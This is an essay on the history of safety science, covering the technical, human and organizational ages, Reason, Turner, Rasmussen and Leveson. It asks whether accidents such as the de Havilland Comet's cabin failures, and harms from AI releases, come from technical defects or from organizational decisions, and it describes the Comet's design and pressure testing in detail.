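# Were technical-age accidents organizational decisions? The Comet, AI releases and the causes of accidents

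## The three ages of safety and the reply to them

Safety science studies why accidents happen and how to prevent them. Its practitioners often divide the field's history into three ages. In the technical age, investigators attributed accidents to failures of machines and materials. In the human age, they turned to the mistakes of the people who ran the machines, and in the organizational age, to the companies and agencies that trained, equipped and hurried those people. Andrew Hale and Jan Hovden set out this account in 1998, and it has since become common among safety professionals. Derbyshire and Day, who manage quality and safety at the firm Nuvia, tell their readers that the "geeks" among them may already know it.

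Writers date the ages differently. Darby (2014), in *Right Flight*, reviews the version by Erik Hollnagel, a professor at the University of Southern Denmark. Hollnagel's technical age runs from the Industrial Revolution until some years after the Second World War. His human age begins on 28 March 1979, the day of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and lasts barely a decade. It ends after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the reactor explosion at Chernobyl and the collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife convinced people that they had to look at the organization as well as the operator. The Tenerife collision does not fit this sequence, because it happened in 1977, two years before the human age began. *Human Factors in Security Research* (2021) instead divides the literature into five stages.

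The US President's commission on the Three Mile Island accident gave technical, human and organizational explanations for it. *Safety management systems from Three Mile Island to Piper Alpha* (Swuste, Groeneweg and colleagues, 2017) summarizes its findings. A technical explanation traces an accident to the failure of a machine or a material. At Three Mile Island, a water pump failed, pressure rose in the primary cooling circuit, and radioactive gas escaped through an open safety valve. A human explanation traces an accident to what the people at the controls did or failed to do. The operators had over a hundred alarms sounding at once and struggled to pick out the ones that mattered. An organizational explanation traces an accident to how an organization decided, managed, resourced or supervised the work. The plant's owners had trained the operators badly and given them contradictory procedures,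 the responsible managers ran several sites from an office hundreds of kilometres away, and no safety analysis had covered this combination of conditions.

### Reason on organizational accidents

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, supplied much of the theory behind the organizational age. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) reviewed disasters including the Bhopal chemical leak, Challenger, Chernobyl, the Zeebrugge ferry capsizing and the King's Cross station fire in London. He concluded that the greatest dangers now came from "the insidious accumulation of delayed-action human failures", most of them in organizations and their management, more than from major component breakdowns or operators' slips.

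Reason distinguishes active from latent failures. An active failure is an error or violation with an immediate bad effect, usually committed by a pilot, a driver or someone in a control room. A latent failure is a decision or action, usually by designers, senior managers, regulators or maintenance staff, whose damage may lie dormant for a long time until it combines with a local trigger. At Zeebrugge, the active failure was the crew's leaving harbour with the bow doors open. The crew was also overworked and short-handed, and management was pressing it to keep to the docking schedule at Dover. In Reason's account, each of these conditions was necessary, but none was enough on its own.

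Reason took his figures from the American nuclear industry, where the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and counted 387 root causes. Human performance problems made up 52% of them, design deficiencies 33% and manufacturing deficiencies 7%, with the rest external or unknown. Reason concluded that at least 92% of the causes were man-made and that operators had initiated only about 8%.

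The 92% is the sum of the three large categories, and 40 of its points are faulty design and faulty manufacture, which an engineer of 1950 would have classed as technical failures. Reason counts them as man-made because people designed and made the parts. That is true of nearly any broken part in any century, and much of the dispute about the technical age is about whether this reclassification tells anyone something new about the accident.

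Reason's statement was also limited to technologies with so many engineered safeguards that a single mechanical or human failure could seldom cause an accident. He thought simpler systems would probably need fewer latent failures for an accident, since they have fewer defences. He was describing mature, heavily defended technologies as they were by 1990, which leaves open what to expect of a new one.

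### The claim about AI and the reply to it

One could easily infer from this that artificial intelligence is in its technical age. The large trained models behind current AI products are a young technology, and developers cannot yet fully specify or check what a model has learned. On this view, when an AI system does harm, the most likely source is a model-level defect, meaning a fault in what the model has learned to do rather than in how people deploy or supervise it. Organizational causes would matter more later, once the models work, as they did in aviation once aircraft structures became reliable.

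Some evidence suggests that AI is now in a technical age like those of earlier industries. In an essay carried by vivaero's *flying is safe thanks to data* (2025), a researcher of air-travel safety likens today's AI industry to the early years of flying, which were much less safe. The Wright brothers had their first accident in 1903, on the day of their first powered flights, and the first death in an aircraft accident followed in 1908. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts, which found that at the start of 2025 technical methods could not reliably prevent even "overtly unsafe outputs".

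Nobody has shown that model-level defects cause most AI incidents. Doing so would require investigating a fair sample of incidents and sorting their causes, and the material for that hardly exists. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which studies a public database of AI incidents, most entries rest on media reports and lack the technical detail needed to determine what went wrong. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the causal analysis of AI incidents as still nascent. So the claim is, for now, inferred from how new the technology is. The claim that organizations cause most AI incidents lacks the same data.

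The reply is that accidents in the technical age were organizational too, because a faulty machine can hurt the public only after someone with authority has put it into use. De Havilland chose to put the Comet, the first jet airliner, into passenger service with a cabin that turned out to crack from metal fatigue. The developers of an American healthcare model chose patients' past costs as the measure of how ill they were, and others then used the model to allocate care. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because the healthcare system had spent less on them for equivalent conditions.

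The healthcare case comes from *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), in which Kroll, Smart and colleagues take a position close to the reply. They write from system safety, an engineering tradition that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its management. They complain that most AI safety research tries to make a component more reliable, through better models, more benchmarks or added filters. They argue that none of this establishes safety, since accidents can occur when every component meets its specification. Dobbe makes the same complaint, and his earlier *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites work with Deborah Raji for the view that technical components alone cannot explain AI accidents.

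The paper by Kroll and colleagues defines an "AI system" to include review processes, procurement, incentives, cultural practices and political and economic forces. Under that definition, almost any AI accident counts as having an organizational contribution before anyone has investigated it. The paper also says that the hazards behind the famous disasters were well known beforehand and that people failed to act on them. A few pages later, it says that designers who had foreseen a failure would probably have designed it out. Each claim is plausible for some accidents, but they can hardly both be the general rule, and the reply is much easier to defend for accidents that somebody foresaw.

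### Two readings of the "ages"

The dispute is partly about what the ages describe. They could be a history of causes, in which machines actually produced most accidents before 1950 or so and organizations produce most of them now. Or they could be a history of where investigators looked and what they counted as an answer.

Suppose a factory boiler burst in 1850 and the coroner found a split iron plate. If the technical age is a history of causes, it implies that bad iron killed the workers and that better iron was the remedy. A history of inquiry implies only that the coroner looked no further than the iron. The owner may have been running the boiler above its safe pressure to finish an order, or he may have been a careful man who happened to buy a bad boiler, and we can't tell which from the verdict.

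Writers on safety mix the history of what caused accidents with the history of how people explained them. Hollnagel does both in one sentence about the technical age, saying that technology was "clunky and unreliable" and that people had not yet learned to analyse its risks systematically. Derbyshire and Day describe a belief of that age, that most accidents came from technological failure and that fixing the machine would put things right. *Human Factors in Security Research* likewise describes the arrival of systems thinking as a change of question, from who is responsible to what is responsible. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Prevention* chapter explains how the causes themselves could change, whatever the fashion in explanations. As machinery becomes more reliable, accidents become fewer and human error accounts for a larger share of those that remain. That is very likely right as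 far as it goes.

The reply is an objection to the three ages as a history of what caused accidents. It is compatible with the three ages as a history of what investigators asked about, and without something like that history it would not explain why so few technical-age investigators reported organizational causes. But that history does not prove the reply, because if nobody asked about the boiler's owner, we do not know what he did.

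Investigators may also have had a decent reason for stopping at technical causes. Hollnagel thinks people can have some confidence in the answers when they assess a technical system, but much less when they assess a human factor or an organization, because the questions they ask there are "less meaningful", perhaps meaningless. A laboratory can load a sheet of aluminium until it cracks, but no comparable test exists for a company's attitude to risk, so an organizational explanation is easier to offer and harder to refute.

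Investigators' training can shape the causes they find in AI failures too. Dobbe finds it understandable that AI safety relies on technical concepts, since computer scientists and software engineers dominate the field. When they examine an AI failure, they will tend to find a fault in a model, because that is the kind of fault they are equipped to find. Scholars of system safety likewise tend to find causes in the wider system.

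### Managerial explanations before the organizational age

Several people blamed management for accidents well before 1980, one of them by 1910, so the ages do not record a strict sequence of ideas.

Crystal Eastman's *Work Accidents and the Law* came out that year. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Progressive Era Investigations*, the book grew out of the Pittsburgh Survey, a study of living and working conditions in the steel city that the Russell Sage Foundation sponsored in 1907 and 1908. Eastman also drew up a "death calendar", which marked the work-related deaths in Allegheny County day by day over a year. In a speech that Speaking While Female reprints, she held the employer or his representative responsible for 30% of the fatal accidents, the dead man or his fellow workmen for another 30%, both sides for 10%, and nobody for the remaining 30%. Employers were therefore at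 least partly responsible for 40% of the deaths. Eastman added that what looked like carelessness by the workmen was more often ignorance, or inattention caused by long hours and intense work. Her figures rest largely on inquest evidence and concern responsibility, which is not quite the same as cause, but her reasoning amounts to an organizational explanation of accidents, though she did not call it that.

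In the 1920s, DeBlois went further. He saw an accident as a sequence of events that begins with a hazard, and *Drawings, Posters and Metaphors in Safety Science* describes him as putting management decisions at the centre of that sequence. According to TU Delft's *History of Safety Science*, he broke with the American "Safety First" movement by holding management, not workers, responsible for safety.

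Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at the Travelers insurance company, supports the reply less than he might seem to, because he emphasized managers' role in preventing accidents much more than their role in causing them. He wanted safety services built into the firm, and he appealed to managers' financial interests by estimating that the indirect costs of accidents were four times the workers' compensation. But he pictured an accident as a row of falling dominoes, with the victim's unsafe act in the middle.

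Eastman and DeBlois were in the minority. TU Delft's history reports that publications from 1910 to 1930 often blamed the worker in 75 to 90% of cases. This fits poorly with the three-ages account, because those decades lie deep inside the technical age and the prevailing explanation was a human one. Swuste, van Gulijk and colleagues (2015), in *Developments in the Safety Science Domain and in Safety Management*, find that "unsafe acts" remained the dominant explanation until long after the Second World War. Their review suggests that part of the account may still hold. After the war, research on everyday work injuries and research on large technical hazards became fairly separate fields. In chemical plants, nuclear power and aerospace, engineers worked on containing substances and calculating the chance that a part would fail. The technical age describes this second field reasonably well,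 and the Comet belonged to it.

By the 1970s, writers in both fields were linking accidents to management. In 1971 Dan Petersen called unsafe acts symptoms of faulty management. Two years later William Johnson produced the Management Oversight and Risk Tree for the US Atomic Energy Commission, a method for working backwards from an accident through everything that had to fail, including the management system. In 1976 the sociologist Barry Turner studied three British disasters, among them the collapse of a colliery tip onto the village of Aberfan, and looked for the causes in long, branching chains of events and decisions within organizations. He extended the work to 84 accident reports in 1978. Swuste and colleagues caution that, in all such studies, warnings look clear to someone who already knows the outcome, while workers at the time may have noticed only vague signs of trouble.

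An explosion at the Nypro chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 workers in 1974, and judgments of the company's safety management depended on who investigated. The official report described a management conscious of safety, found no sign that production had come first, and noted a shortage of technical support staff. Other authors who studied the explosion in the same decade found very low standards of safety management and production dominating safety. In 1979, the commission on Three Mile Island, the accident that is supposed to have opened the human age, cited the organization's inadequate safety management alongside technical failures and human error.

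## The argument that every accident began with a decision

Someone can make the reply about an accident without knowing anything about how managers ran the company. It is enough to know that the machine was in service when it failed. Laid out step by step, the argument has four premises:

1. A system harms people only if someone with authority put it into use.
2. That person could have waited, tested the system further or limited its use.
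3. If they had done so, the accident would not have happened.
4. A decision on which an accident depends in this way is one of its causes.

Every such accident, on this argument, had an organizational cause. People who accept it go on to draw conclusions of very different strength:

- A decision was among the causes of the accident.
- The decision was the main cause.
- The decision was a bad one.
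- Changing how people make such decisions is the best way to prevent similar accidents.

The premises support only the weakest of these, that a decision was among the causes. Suppose a bus company buys a new bus, and a wheel comes off on a hill because the metal had a crack deep inside it. The company's manager had signed the bus into service after the usual inspection. If she had kept it in the garage, the accident would not have happened, so her signature was one of its causes. But the accident depended just as much on the cracked wheel, and the premises give no reason to rank one cause above the other. They also give no reason to think she decided badly, since any sensible manager might have signed. The best remedy may be for the foundry to X-ray its wheels. That is also a decision, but if it counts, then every remedy changes a decision, and the advice to change decisions no longer recommends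 anything in particular.

Even the weakest conclusion depends on the further assumption that a decision by a person in authority counts as an organizational cause. This is reasonable for de Havilland, which had designers, a test programme and airline customers, but less so for the Wright brothers, who designed, owned and flew their own machine.

The second and third premises also have to be about the same alternative. If the manager had never let the bus out, there would have been no accident, but no bus company can work like that. If she had waited a month, which she could easily have done, the wheel would have come off a month later. If she had ordered more tests, they would have helped only if a test available then could find a crack inside a wheel. So the argument works only where some realistic step would have exposed the flaw or kept people away from it, and for some accidents there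 may have been no such step.

The first premise holds in nearly every case, though it often applies to more than one person. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety work. Traditional engineers assess a system where people will use it, which for a self-driving car means the road layout, speed limits and weather. Researchers on the most advanced AI models usually assess the model apart from any particular use, asking for instance whether it can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. When a developer releases such a model and a hospital or bank later builds it into a service, both have put something into use, and the argument gives no way to choose between them.

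### Turner, Rasmussen and Leveson

Barry Turner, the sociologist who studied the Aberfan disaster, set out his theory in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). In his model, a disaster begins long before anything breaks. People hold accepted beliefs about the hazards of their work and take precautions based on them. Events that conflict with those beliefs then accumulate during what he called an incubation period, but nobody notices or understands them. Finally, a triggering event exposes a gap in defences that everyone had thought secure. Turner listed typical reasons people miss the signs: rigid beliefs, a visible problem that distracts them from a bigger one, disregard for complaints from outsiders, neglect of regulations, and reluctance to fear the worst. The retrospective *Barry Turner* reprints many of the book's central passages.

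Turner thought an individual could rarely cause a large disaster by a single error, because causing one takes time and the resources of a large organization. His reasoning supports the claim that organizations contribute to large disasters, but gives little support to the claim that one release decision is the main cause. Once enough predisposing factors had built up, he wrote, "the nature of the last error is relatively unimportant". He also warned against judging decision-makers too harshly in hindsight, and thought people's ability to prevent disasters was limited. His model fits an established industry better than a new machine, because it starts from defences that people have come to trust.

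Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk for decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, gives even less support to the view that a single decision matters most. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, drew the Zeebrugge ferry accident as a branching tree. A shipyard added the weight of new equipment, truck companies overloaded their vehicles, passenger managers accepted excess numbers, and operations managers transferred the ship to Zeebrugge and imposed time pressure. Each was trying to cut its own costs, and none could see the whole picture. Rasmussen found it "very difficult to isolate proper decisions" because people at work mostly choose among familiar options by habit and know-how.

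He did, however, hold organizations mainly responsible. According to Rasmussen, the court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl showed a systematic drift towards accidents, under pressure for cost-effectiveness in a competitive environment. The evidence is weaker than he suggests. Flixborough's investigators disagreed about whether production had come first. Chernobyl was a Soviet state plant with no commercial rivals. Kroll and colleagues do describe pressure there, from a Politburo that wanted nuclear plants built faster and from nearby factories with production quotas, but it could hardly be called competitive.

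Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* follows one such drift in detail. In 2000 an Alaska Airlines MD-80, flight 261, crashed into the Pacific off California after the mechanism that moved its horizontal tailplane snapped. The thread of a nut in the mechanism had worn away for lack of grease. The manufacturer had originally recommended greasing it every 300 to 350 flight hours. Committees of regulators, manufacturers and airlines shaped the maintenance rules, and the interval grew to 700 hours in 1985, 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991 and 1,600 in 1994. By 1996 it was eight months, or about 2,550 hours at Alaska's rate of flying.

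It is hard to say which of these extensions the accident depended on. The parts recovered from the sea floor showed no sign of adequate greasing even at the last scheduled time, so a shorter scheduled interval might have changed nothing. A later decision, in 1997, does fit the premises. The airline's mechanics in Oakland measured the wear at exactly the allowed limit, 0.040 inch. Six days later, after a second and more favourable measurement, the airline returned the aircraft to service with the old parts, having no new ones in stock. It could have waited for new parts, which would probably have prevented the crash, but the rules allowed the aircraft to fly. Dekker concludes that accidents like this come from normal people doing normal work under ordinary pressure, and that "monumentally bad decisions" do not precede them. He accepts that decisions cause accidents but largely rejects the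 idea that the decisions were bad.

Dekker summarizes the accident model of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety. In her model, an organization consists of levels, each of which constrains the level below, as a regulator constrains an airline and the airline its workshops. People lose control of a hazard when a constraint is missing or weak, or when those who set it misunderstand what happens below them. Leveson rejects explaining accidents in complex systems as chains of events, according to the list of her lessons in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. The argument that every accident began with a decision relies on a very short chain of events, from the decision to the accident.

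Leveson also comes close to accepting the three-ages account's claim that there was a technical age, at least as a description of what caused accidents. According to Dobbe, she holds that improving component reliability was a good proxy for safety when most accidents involved a failed component, but no longer is. Her theory strongly supports organizational remedies in modern, software-heavy systems, but gives much weaker support to the claim that early accidents were organizational as well.

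### The argument applied to AI

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe (2024) make this argument about AI by matching real accidents to three categories of problem from a well-known 2016 technical paper. In one accident, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 after its software failed to identify her as she crossed the road. In another, a Tesla on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, hit a truck in Florida in May 2016 after failing to distinguish the truck's white side from the sky.

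Both machines malfunctioned, but Raji and Dobbe point out that the companies were in effect testing them on public roads and had to expect failures, so the safeguards around the machines were what mattered. Uber's managers could review their test drivers' behavior afterwards but rarely did. The driver in Tempe had been looking at her phone, and federal investigators criticized the company's "inadequate safety culture". The Tesla driver relied too heavily on Autopilot, and the car's method of checking his attention through the steering wheel was ineffective.

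These cases are good evidence that a decision was among the causes and, at Uber, that it was a bad one. They are weak evidence for the paper's wider conclusion, that such cases are hardly ever attributed to a technological malfunction in reports, because Raji and Dobbe used only a handful of examples, chosen to illustrate the categories. The Tesla steering-wheel check is also a piece of engineering, and another investigator could reasonably call it a technical defect.

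Dobbe's later response to the International AI Safety Report comes closer to assigning blame. He argues that once a developer knows a model malfunctions in use, the developer can foresee the harm even if users can't, and those who develop or deploy the system are responsible for preventing it. Following Leveson, he also argues that a reliable model is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. An accurate facial recognition system can reliably help a malicious owner persecute people. An AI weather forecast can be wrong without endangering an aircraft, because pilots get fresh measurements and know how to handle sudden changes in the weather. The weather example weakens the claim that a defect in a model explains an accident by itself, but it doesn't help show that whoever released the model made a bad decision.

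Writers sometimes cite the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the same view, but their argument is mainly about misuse. *AI safety is not a model property*, which they published in AI Snake Oil in 2024, uses the example of phishing emails, which trick people into following a dangerous link. The email looks like any other, and the harm lies in the linked web page, which the model has no access to. To stop a model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails. They say that their argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and other kinds of failure, and they make exceptions even for some misuse, such as sexual images of children.

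They do not call work on models useless either. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the best place to intervene is sometimes the model and sometimes the system around it, and that a blanket rule either way is unhelpful. Kroll and colleagues recommend mostly organizational measures, such as giving critics inside a company real power over decisions, but they also say they do not dismiss technical work. Even among writers sympathetic to the reply, few hold that changing decisions is always the best remedy.

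### The triviality objection

Every machine that has hurt someone was in use because somebody had put it into use. The argument therefore gives every accident an organizational cause before anyone investigates it. This applies equally to the bus with the cracked wheel, flight 261 and the car in Tempe. Because the conclusion is true of every accident, it cannot be used to distinguish accidents caused by a reckless company from those that happened to a careful one through bad luck. Nor does it refute the view that technical failures explain most early accidents, which is compatible with people having built the machines and chosen to run them.

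The same decisions also precede all the occasions when nothing goes wrong. Suppose an airline operates 10,000 flights and one aircraft crashes because of a flaw in its wing. Someone authorized each of those flights, including the 9,999 that landed safely. The authorization was necessary for the crash, but it doesn't explain why this aircraft crashed and the others didn't. The flaw in the wing does explain it, if the other aircraft didn't have the same flaw.

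Charles Perrow, the American sociologist who wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984), saw a related weakness in accident inquiries, which examine systems that failed but leave out systems with the same characteristics that have not. Kroll and colleagues write that the preconditions of disaster are widespread in the information technology sector, including constant rush work, weak internal controls and a culture that discourages bad news. If these conditions are as common as they say, we can't predict from them alone where the next disaster will happen. That would require a comparison with companies that share the conditions and have had no disaster.

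The same reasoning also implies that every industrial accident had a technical cause. Rasmussen himself says that people get hurt in these accidents through some physical process. The engineers could have designed the machine differently, and a stronger or simpler design would have prevented the accident. If an accident depends on a property of the machine, that property is one of its causes. This applies even to the accidents that first made people look at organizations. A rubber seal failed in the cold on the space shuttle Challenger, and a seal that stayed flexible would have prevented the loss, whatever the managers had decided. Challenger had both a technical and an organizational cause, so neither argument can show that it was one kind of accident and not the other.

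Perrow objected to this way of thinking even though he believed the vast majority of disasters had organizational and sociocultural causes. Reviewing a book that drew heavily on Turner, he complained that its general model of organizational learning repeated the failure of 1960s system theory, in which "everything is (equally) important, connected and must be taken into account".

The argument has some use despite the objection. It gives a coroner a reason to look beyond the split iron plate and ask whether the owner's decisions contributed to the accident. But he would still have to find out what the owner did.

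### Was the decision defective?

The best answer to the objection is to drop the claim about every accident and ask whether the decision behind a particular accident was defective by the standards and evidence of the time. A decision was defective if the people who made it fell short of what competent people in the field then accepted, or if they went ahead against evidence that they had or could reasonably have obtained. Only some decisions fail this test, so the result is informative about the particular accident.

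The manager who signed for the bus meets this test, but by Kroll and colleagues' account the launch of Challenger fails it, because a few engineers had repeatedly warned that the risk of failure rose below the temperatures for which the rockets were designed. Boeing's handling of the 737 MAX, which crashed twice in 2018 and 2019, probably fails too. Kroll and colleagues report that the company defended a new subsystem to regulators by pointing to its record on the KC-46, a military tanker. The subsystem differed in key ways on the airliner, and Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences. *The 737 MAX disaster as an organizational failure*, a post on the blog Understanding Society written before the formal investigations ended, concluded from public sources that the system could fail in foreseeable flight conditions.

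The evidence on Flight 261 is mixed. Each extension of the greasing interval looked reasonable to the people who made it, and Dekker insists that nobody broke a rule. But he also reports that the airline checked for wear with a single tool, which it had made itself and which fell far short of the manufacturer's specification at the time. Dekker treats the tool as part of normal work, and it probably did seem normal to the mechanics, but daily use did not make its readings more accurate.

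In *Organizational Disasters*, Choo (2008) attributes these disasters to three information problems: blind spots in what people know, denial of risk, and structures that impede information. Denying a risk that others have pointed out is almost by definition a defective decision, but a blind spot may be nobody's fault, especially if everyone else in the field had it too.

The people who run an industry can strongly influence its standards. Turner observed that powerful groups specify which hazards they recognize and which precautions they consider necessary. According to the Understanding Society post, the US Federal Aviation Administration deferred to Boeing's claims of expertise during certification. A company can too easily meet standards it wrote itself. A new field may have hardly any standards because, as Dobbe notes, safety norms for a new technology have often taken decades to settle.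 Judgments of an AI release then have to rest mainly on the evidence its developer had or could have had.

A company can also avoid gathering evidence of danger. Narayanan and Kapoor describe why an AI developer might do this. If it works hard to find out whether hackers can use a model, it may have to admit that it released the model knowingly, so it is "much better for them to not find out". The test therefore has to include evidence that people could have obtained with reasonable effort. But hindsight is more likely to affect an investigator's judgment of what people could have obtained, so the safest evidence of a defective decision is a document from before the accident, such as a written warning or a record of a failed test.

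### Firms under competitive pressure

The second premise, that the person in charge could have waited, is easy to accept for the manager of a municipal bus company but harder for a firm whose rivals are about to sell the same thing. Rasmussen described people at work as moving within boundaries set by economic failure, unacceptable workload and accidents. Pressure to avoid the first two pushes them towards the third. A firm that delays a product may fail economically, and a manager who insists on delay may lose the job to someone who won't.

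There is some reason to think AI firms are in this position. According to Dobbe's summary, the International AI Safety Report of 2025 stressed that competitive pressure leads companies to give risk management a lower priority. Kroll and colleagues say AI developers prize speed because they fear losing out to competitors, and they name talk of an "AI race" and safety reviews without veto power as typical symptoms. The list doesn't show that competition decided any particular release, but it is a plausible account of the pressure.

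This kind of pressure makes waiting harder but still possible. The premise also gives the firm other options. A manufacturer that delays an airliner may lose orders. Telling pilots how a new subsystem behaves costs much less, although it may mean more training. A firm that could not afford the delay may well have been able to afford to inform pilots, so the premise usually holds in the form "could have limited its use". Pressure also does not make a defective decision sound. Dekker says that no organization is free of scarcity and competition, and if pressure excused a decision, it would excuse nearly all of them.

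Competition is a more serious problem for the claim about remedies. Suppose two firms have nearly the same product with the same hidden flaw. If one delays release for another year of tests, many of its customers will buy from the other firm and meet the flaw there. An accident with the first firm's product would still depend on that firm's decision to release it, but a different decision would protect few people, while a rule binding both firms would protect them all. The most important decision may then be one by a legislature or a regulator, and regulators face pressures of their own. That is still an organizational cause, but it differs from the original charge against the company that put an unproven machine into service.

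Organizations do sometimes hold back at considerable cost. According to Raji and Dobbe, the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston invested $62 million over five years in a version of IBM's Watson meant to advise on cancer treatment. Privacy law kept the system from using patients' records, so it worked from medical guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to help. The project shut down without any doctor having been confident enough to use it on actual patients. The hospital was a customer, so it faced less pressure than a developer racing its rivals might. Its choice produced no accident report, and cases like it are largely missing from the evidence on what organizations under pressure can do.

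## How de Havilland designed and tested the Comet's cabin

De Havilland built only military aircraft during the Second World War, and at the end of it had to start making civil ones again. It had less freedom than the hospital in Houston, which could give up on Watson and go on treating patients as before. The fullest account of what de Havilland did next is the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), by Lord Cohen, a senior judge, and three technical assessors.

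Ronald Bishop, de Havilland's chief designer, told the inquiry that the company had thought it unwise merely to build another conventional airliner. It had some years' experience with jet fighters and a subsidiary that made jet engines, so it decided to build a jet airliner. It had begun the design by the end of September 1946.

### A jet ordered before it had flown

On 21 January 1947, about four months later, the Minister of Supply and the state airline, the British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), signed a contract to buy Comets from de Havilland. They did not wait for a prototype, so the company could start preparing for production at once. The first prototype flew on 27 July 1949, BOAC began its proving flights in April 1951, and the first paying passengers boarded on 2 May 1952.

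The order was plainly a managerial decision, by the buyers as much as by the company, and it committed them to an aircraft that nobody had built. Its connection to the cracks in the cabin is harder to establish. More than five years passed between the order and the first passenger flight, and de Havilland spent much of that time on tests that no rule required. An early order can make later design changes more expensive, but we can only guess whether this one did.

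Jet engines offered high speed, but the Comet could carry a paying load far enough only if it weighed as little as possible and cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the day. Passengers cannot breathe properly at that height, so the cabin held air at the pressure found at 8,000 feet, even when the aircraft was at 40,000. The difference between the pressure inside and outside, which engineers call the working pressure, or P, was 8¼ lb per square inch, about 50% higher than was usual. It pushed outwards on every square foot of the cabin wall with more than half a ton of force, building up and falling away on each flight.

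### Designing for 2½ times the working pressure

British rules set two strength limits for a pressurized cabin. It had to withstand 1⅓P, or 11 lb per square inch, without permanently changing shape, and its metal could not reach breaking strength below 2P, or 16½ lb. The International Civil Aviation Organization asked for the same. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin for 2½P, more than any country required, and tested it to 2P. For these tests it built a 26-foot front section of the cabin, with typical windows, hatches and a door, and a 24-foot centre section that spanned the opening for the wing.

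De Havilland went beyond the rules for two reasons. Windows, doors and hatches had failed on other aircraft, and the company wanted a wide margin against such failures. It also believed that a cabin that withstood 2P undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service. Other experts agreed, as did the Air Registration Board, the British body that set airworthiness requirements and advised the Minister on certificates.

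De Havilland tested many window panes to very high pressures. It also pressurized the front section to between P and 2P about 30 times, and to slightly more than P another 2,000 times. The company intended the 2,000 cycles to show that the cabin was sound as a pressure vessel, not to measure its resistance to fatigue, but Lord Cohen thought they had undoubtedly added to the company's confidence.

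Fatigue is the weakening of a material by a load applied and removed many times. Metal can break under a repeated load much smaller than the steady load it could carry. The higher the stress relative to the metal's breaking strength, the fewer repetitions it survives. Steel can usually bear a low enough repeated load indefinitely, but aluminium alloys generally have no such safe level. All of this was known by 1946. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* credits Wilhelm Albert with the first article on fatigue, in 1837, and the inquiry's assessors described the principles of designing against it as widely known.

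The stress in a cabin's skin varies from place to place. In a plain cylinder, the stress around the circumference equals the pressure times the radius, divided by the wall thickness. The Comet's fuselage was 10 feet 3 inches across. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962), a report on later tests of another Comet, gives the thickness of the skin along the sides as 0.036 inch (0.9 mm). A pressure of 8¼ lb per square inch gives a stress of about 14,000 lb per square inch, ignoring the frames and stiffeners that carried some of the load.

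A window interrupts the skin, so the force that the missing metal would have carried goes around the opening and builds up at the corners, which engineers call a stress concentration. Tighter corners make the buildup worse, which is why the US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* blames the squarish shape of the Comet's windows, whose corners had a radius of three inches. Atkinson and his colleagues put the general level of stress at the corners at two to three times the level elsewhere in the fuselage.

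A cabin can survive a test to 2P, twice its working pressure, even though a small patch of its metal works at two-thirds of its breaking stress on every flight. Aluminium alloy is ductile, meaning that it can stretch permanently before it breaks. As the pressure approaches 2P, the metal at a corner stretches slightly and the metal around it takes over some of the load. This stretch is too small to see, so the company could not check by eye that a cabin had come through undamaged. The belief that the test also covered fatigue was sensible on its face, because metal working at no more than half its breaking stress ought to last a long time. But surviving 2P shows that the stress at P is that low only in a brittle material such as glass.

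By 1951 aircraft designers had accepted that wings were liable to fatigue, because the wings of certain transport aircraft had failed unexpectedly early under the buffeting of gusts. Repeated loading tests of wings became normal, and de Havilland worked closely on the Comet's with the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government research centre at Farnborough. But until about the middle of 1952 nobody had seen a need for such tests on pressure cabins. Percy Walker, who headed the structures department at Farnborough, could still present the risk of cabin fatigue as news after the accidents. The abstract of Walker (1956), *Pressure‐cabin Fatigue*, reports signs that the fatigue life of cabins was more critical "than had generally been supposed".

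### The stress at the window corners

De Havilland calculated that the stress near the corners of the windows was 28,000 lb per square inch at the working pressure, averaged over a strip of skin two or three inches wide. At 2P the average would be 56,000, and the metal would break at about 65,000, so the company had good reason to expect the cabin to survive. It did not try to calculate the highest stress at any single point, because it thought no method of doing so was reliable and preferred to build specimens and test them.

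De Havilland's test specimens differed from a finished cabin in important ways. The company tested panels of skin about three feet square, each with a window in it, and they withstood nearly 20 lb per square inch, but they were mounted on a stiff steel box. The two large sections needed a stiff bulkhead at every open end, and the windows in the front section lay close to one. Because a bulkhead holds the nearby skin in shape, the stresses around those windows may have been appreciably different from those in a complete cabin. The assessors could not say whether this made the sections stronger or weaker. The company recognized that every test was a compromise and that engineers had to review its results in the light of calculations. However, its own calculation gave only an average stress, which did not show the higher stress at the window corners.

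The higher figure came from Farnborough in 1954, after a complete Comet cabin had failed in a test there. Engineers glued strain gauges, which measure how far a surface stretches, as close as they could to the edge of the skin at a window corner. From the readings, they extrapolated a stress of 43,000 lb per square inch at the edge itself when the cabin was at its working pressure.

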